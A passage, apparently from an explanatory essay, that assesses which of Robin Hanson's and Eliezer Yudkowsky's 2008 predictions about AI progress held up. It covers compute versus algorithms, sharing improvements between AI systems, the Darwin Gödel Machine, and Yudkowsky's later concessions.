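| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, though the evidence is weak |
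| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements in one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done slightly better, and that his preference for tested categories had held up well. Hanson had expected, on economic grounds, that AI designs would become more alike, as other technologies had, and that this would make improvements easier to share. Most leading systems do now use transformers.

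Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, while algorithms for recognising images became about 44 times as efficient. Some readers replied that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from instructions for building a transformer than from a shipment of modern chips. Gundlach's experiments suggest that the benefits of better algorithms and more computing power are hard to separate, because most of the transformer's benefit appears only with a lot of computing.

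Readers also disputed the verdicts on sharing. Some pointed out that companies usually train new models from scratch, and that two models can be combined by averaging their internal numbers only if they share the same early training. Others answered that one model can learn from another's output.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has since provided a more direct test. The agent that had improved itself with an Anthropic model also improved the performance of OpenAI's o3-mini, without further work. This supports Hanson over Yudkowsky, who had argued that an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. However, the benefit to o3-mini was smaller, and the improvements were in the code around the model, which is much easier to copy than what a model has learned.

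The overall score could easily have been different. The two questions about sharing are similar enough to count as one, and if we merge them, each man wins two. 1a3orn alone chose the questions, and left out several topics because the book was too vague about them. On whether progress takes a few big insights or many small ones, both men could claim to be right, depending on what counts as an insight. The scoring also does little to settle the central dispute, since by 2023 nobody had built an AI that could redesign all of its own thinking.

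Yudkowsky has admitted to misjudging some things, but thinks he erred by not going far enough. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had argued in the debate. In his words, "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". As he remembered it, he had told Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain specialised for it. 1a3orn searched the book for this argument and could not find it. Yudkowsky had clearly predicted that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but that is a claim about its range, not the simplicity of its design.

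Yudkowsky conceded less about computing power. He told Ngo that recent progress had needed so much of it because of the researchers' cognitive limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. This could be true, but it can't be checked while people of ordinary ability do the research. It will become easier to test as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky's explanation will be much more plausible if AI systems find designs that do the same job with a thousandth of the computing, and less plausible if they mostly find savings like AlphaEvolve's 1%.
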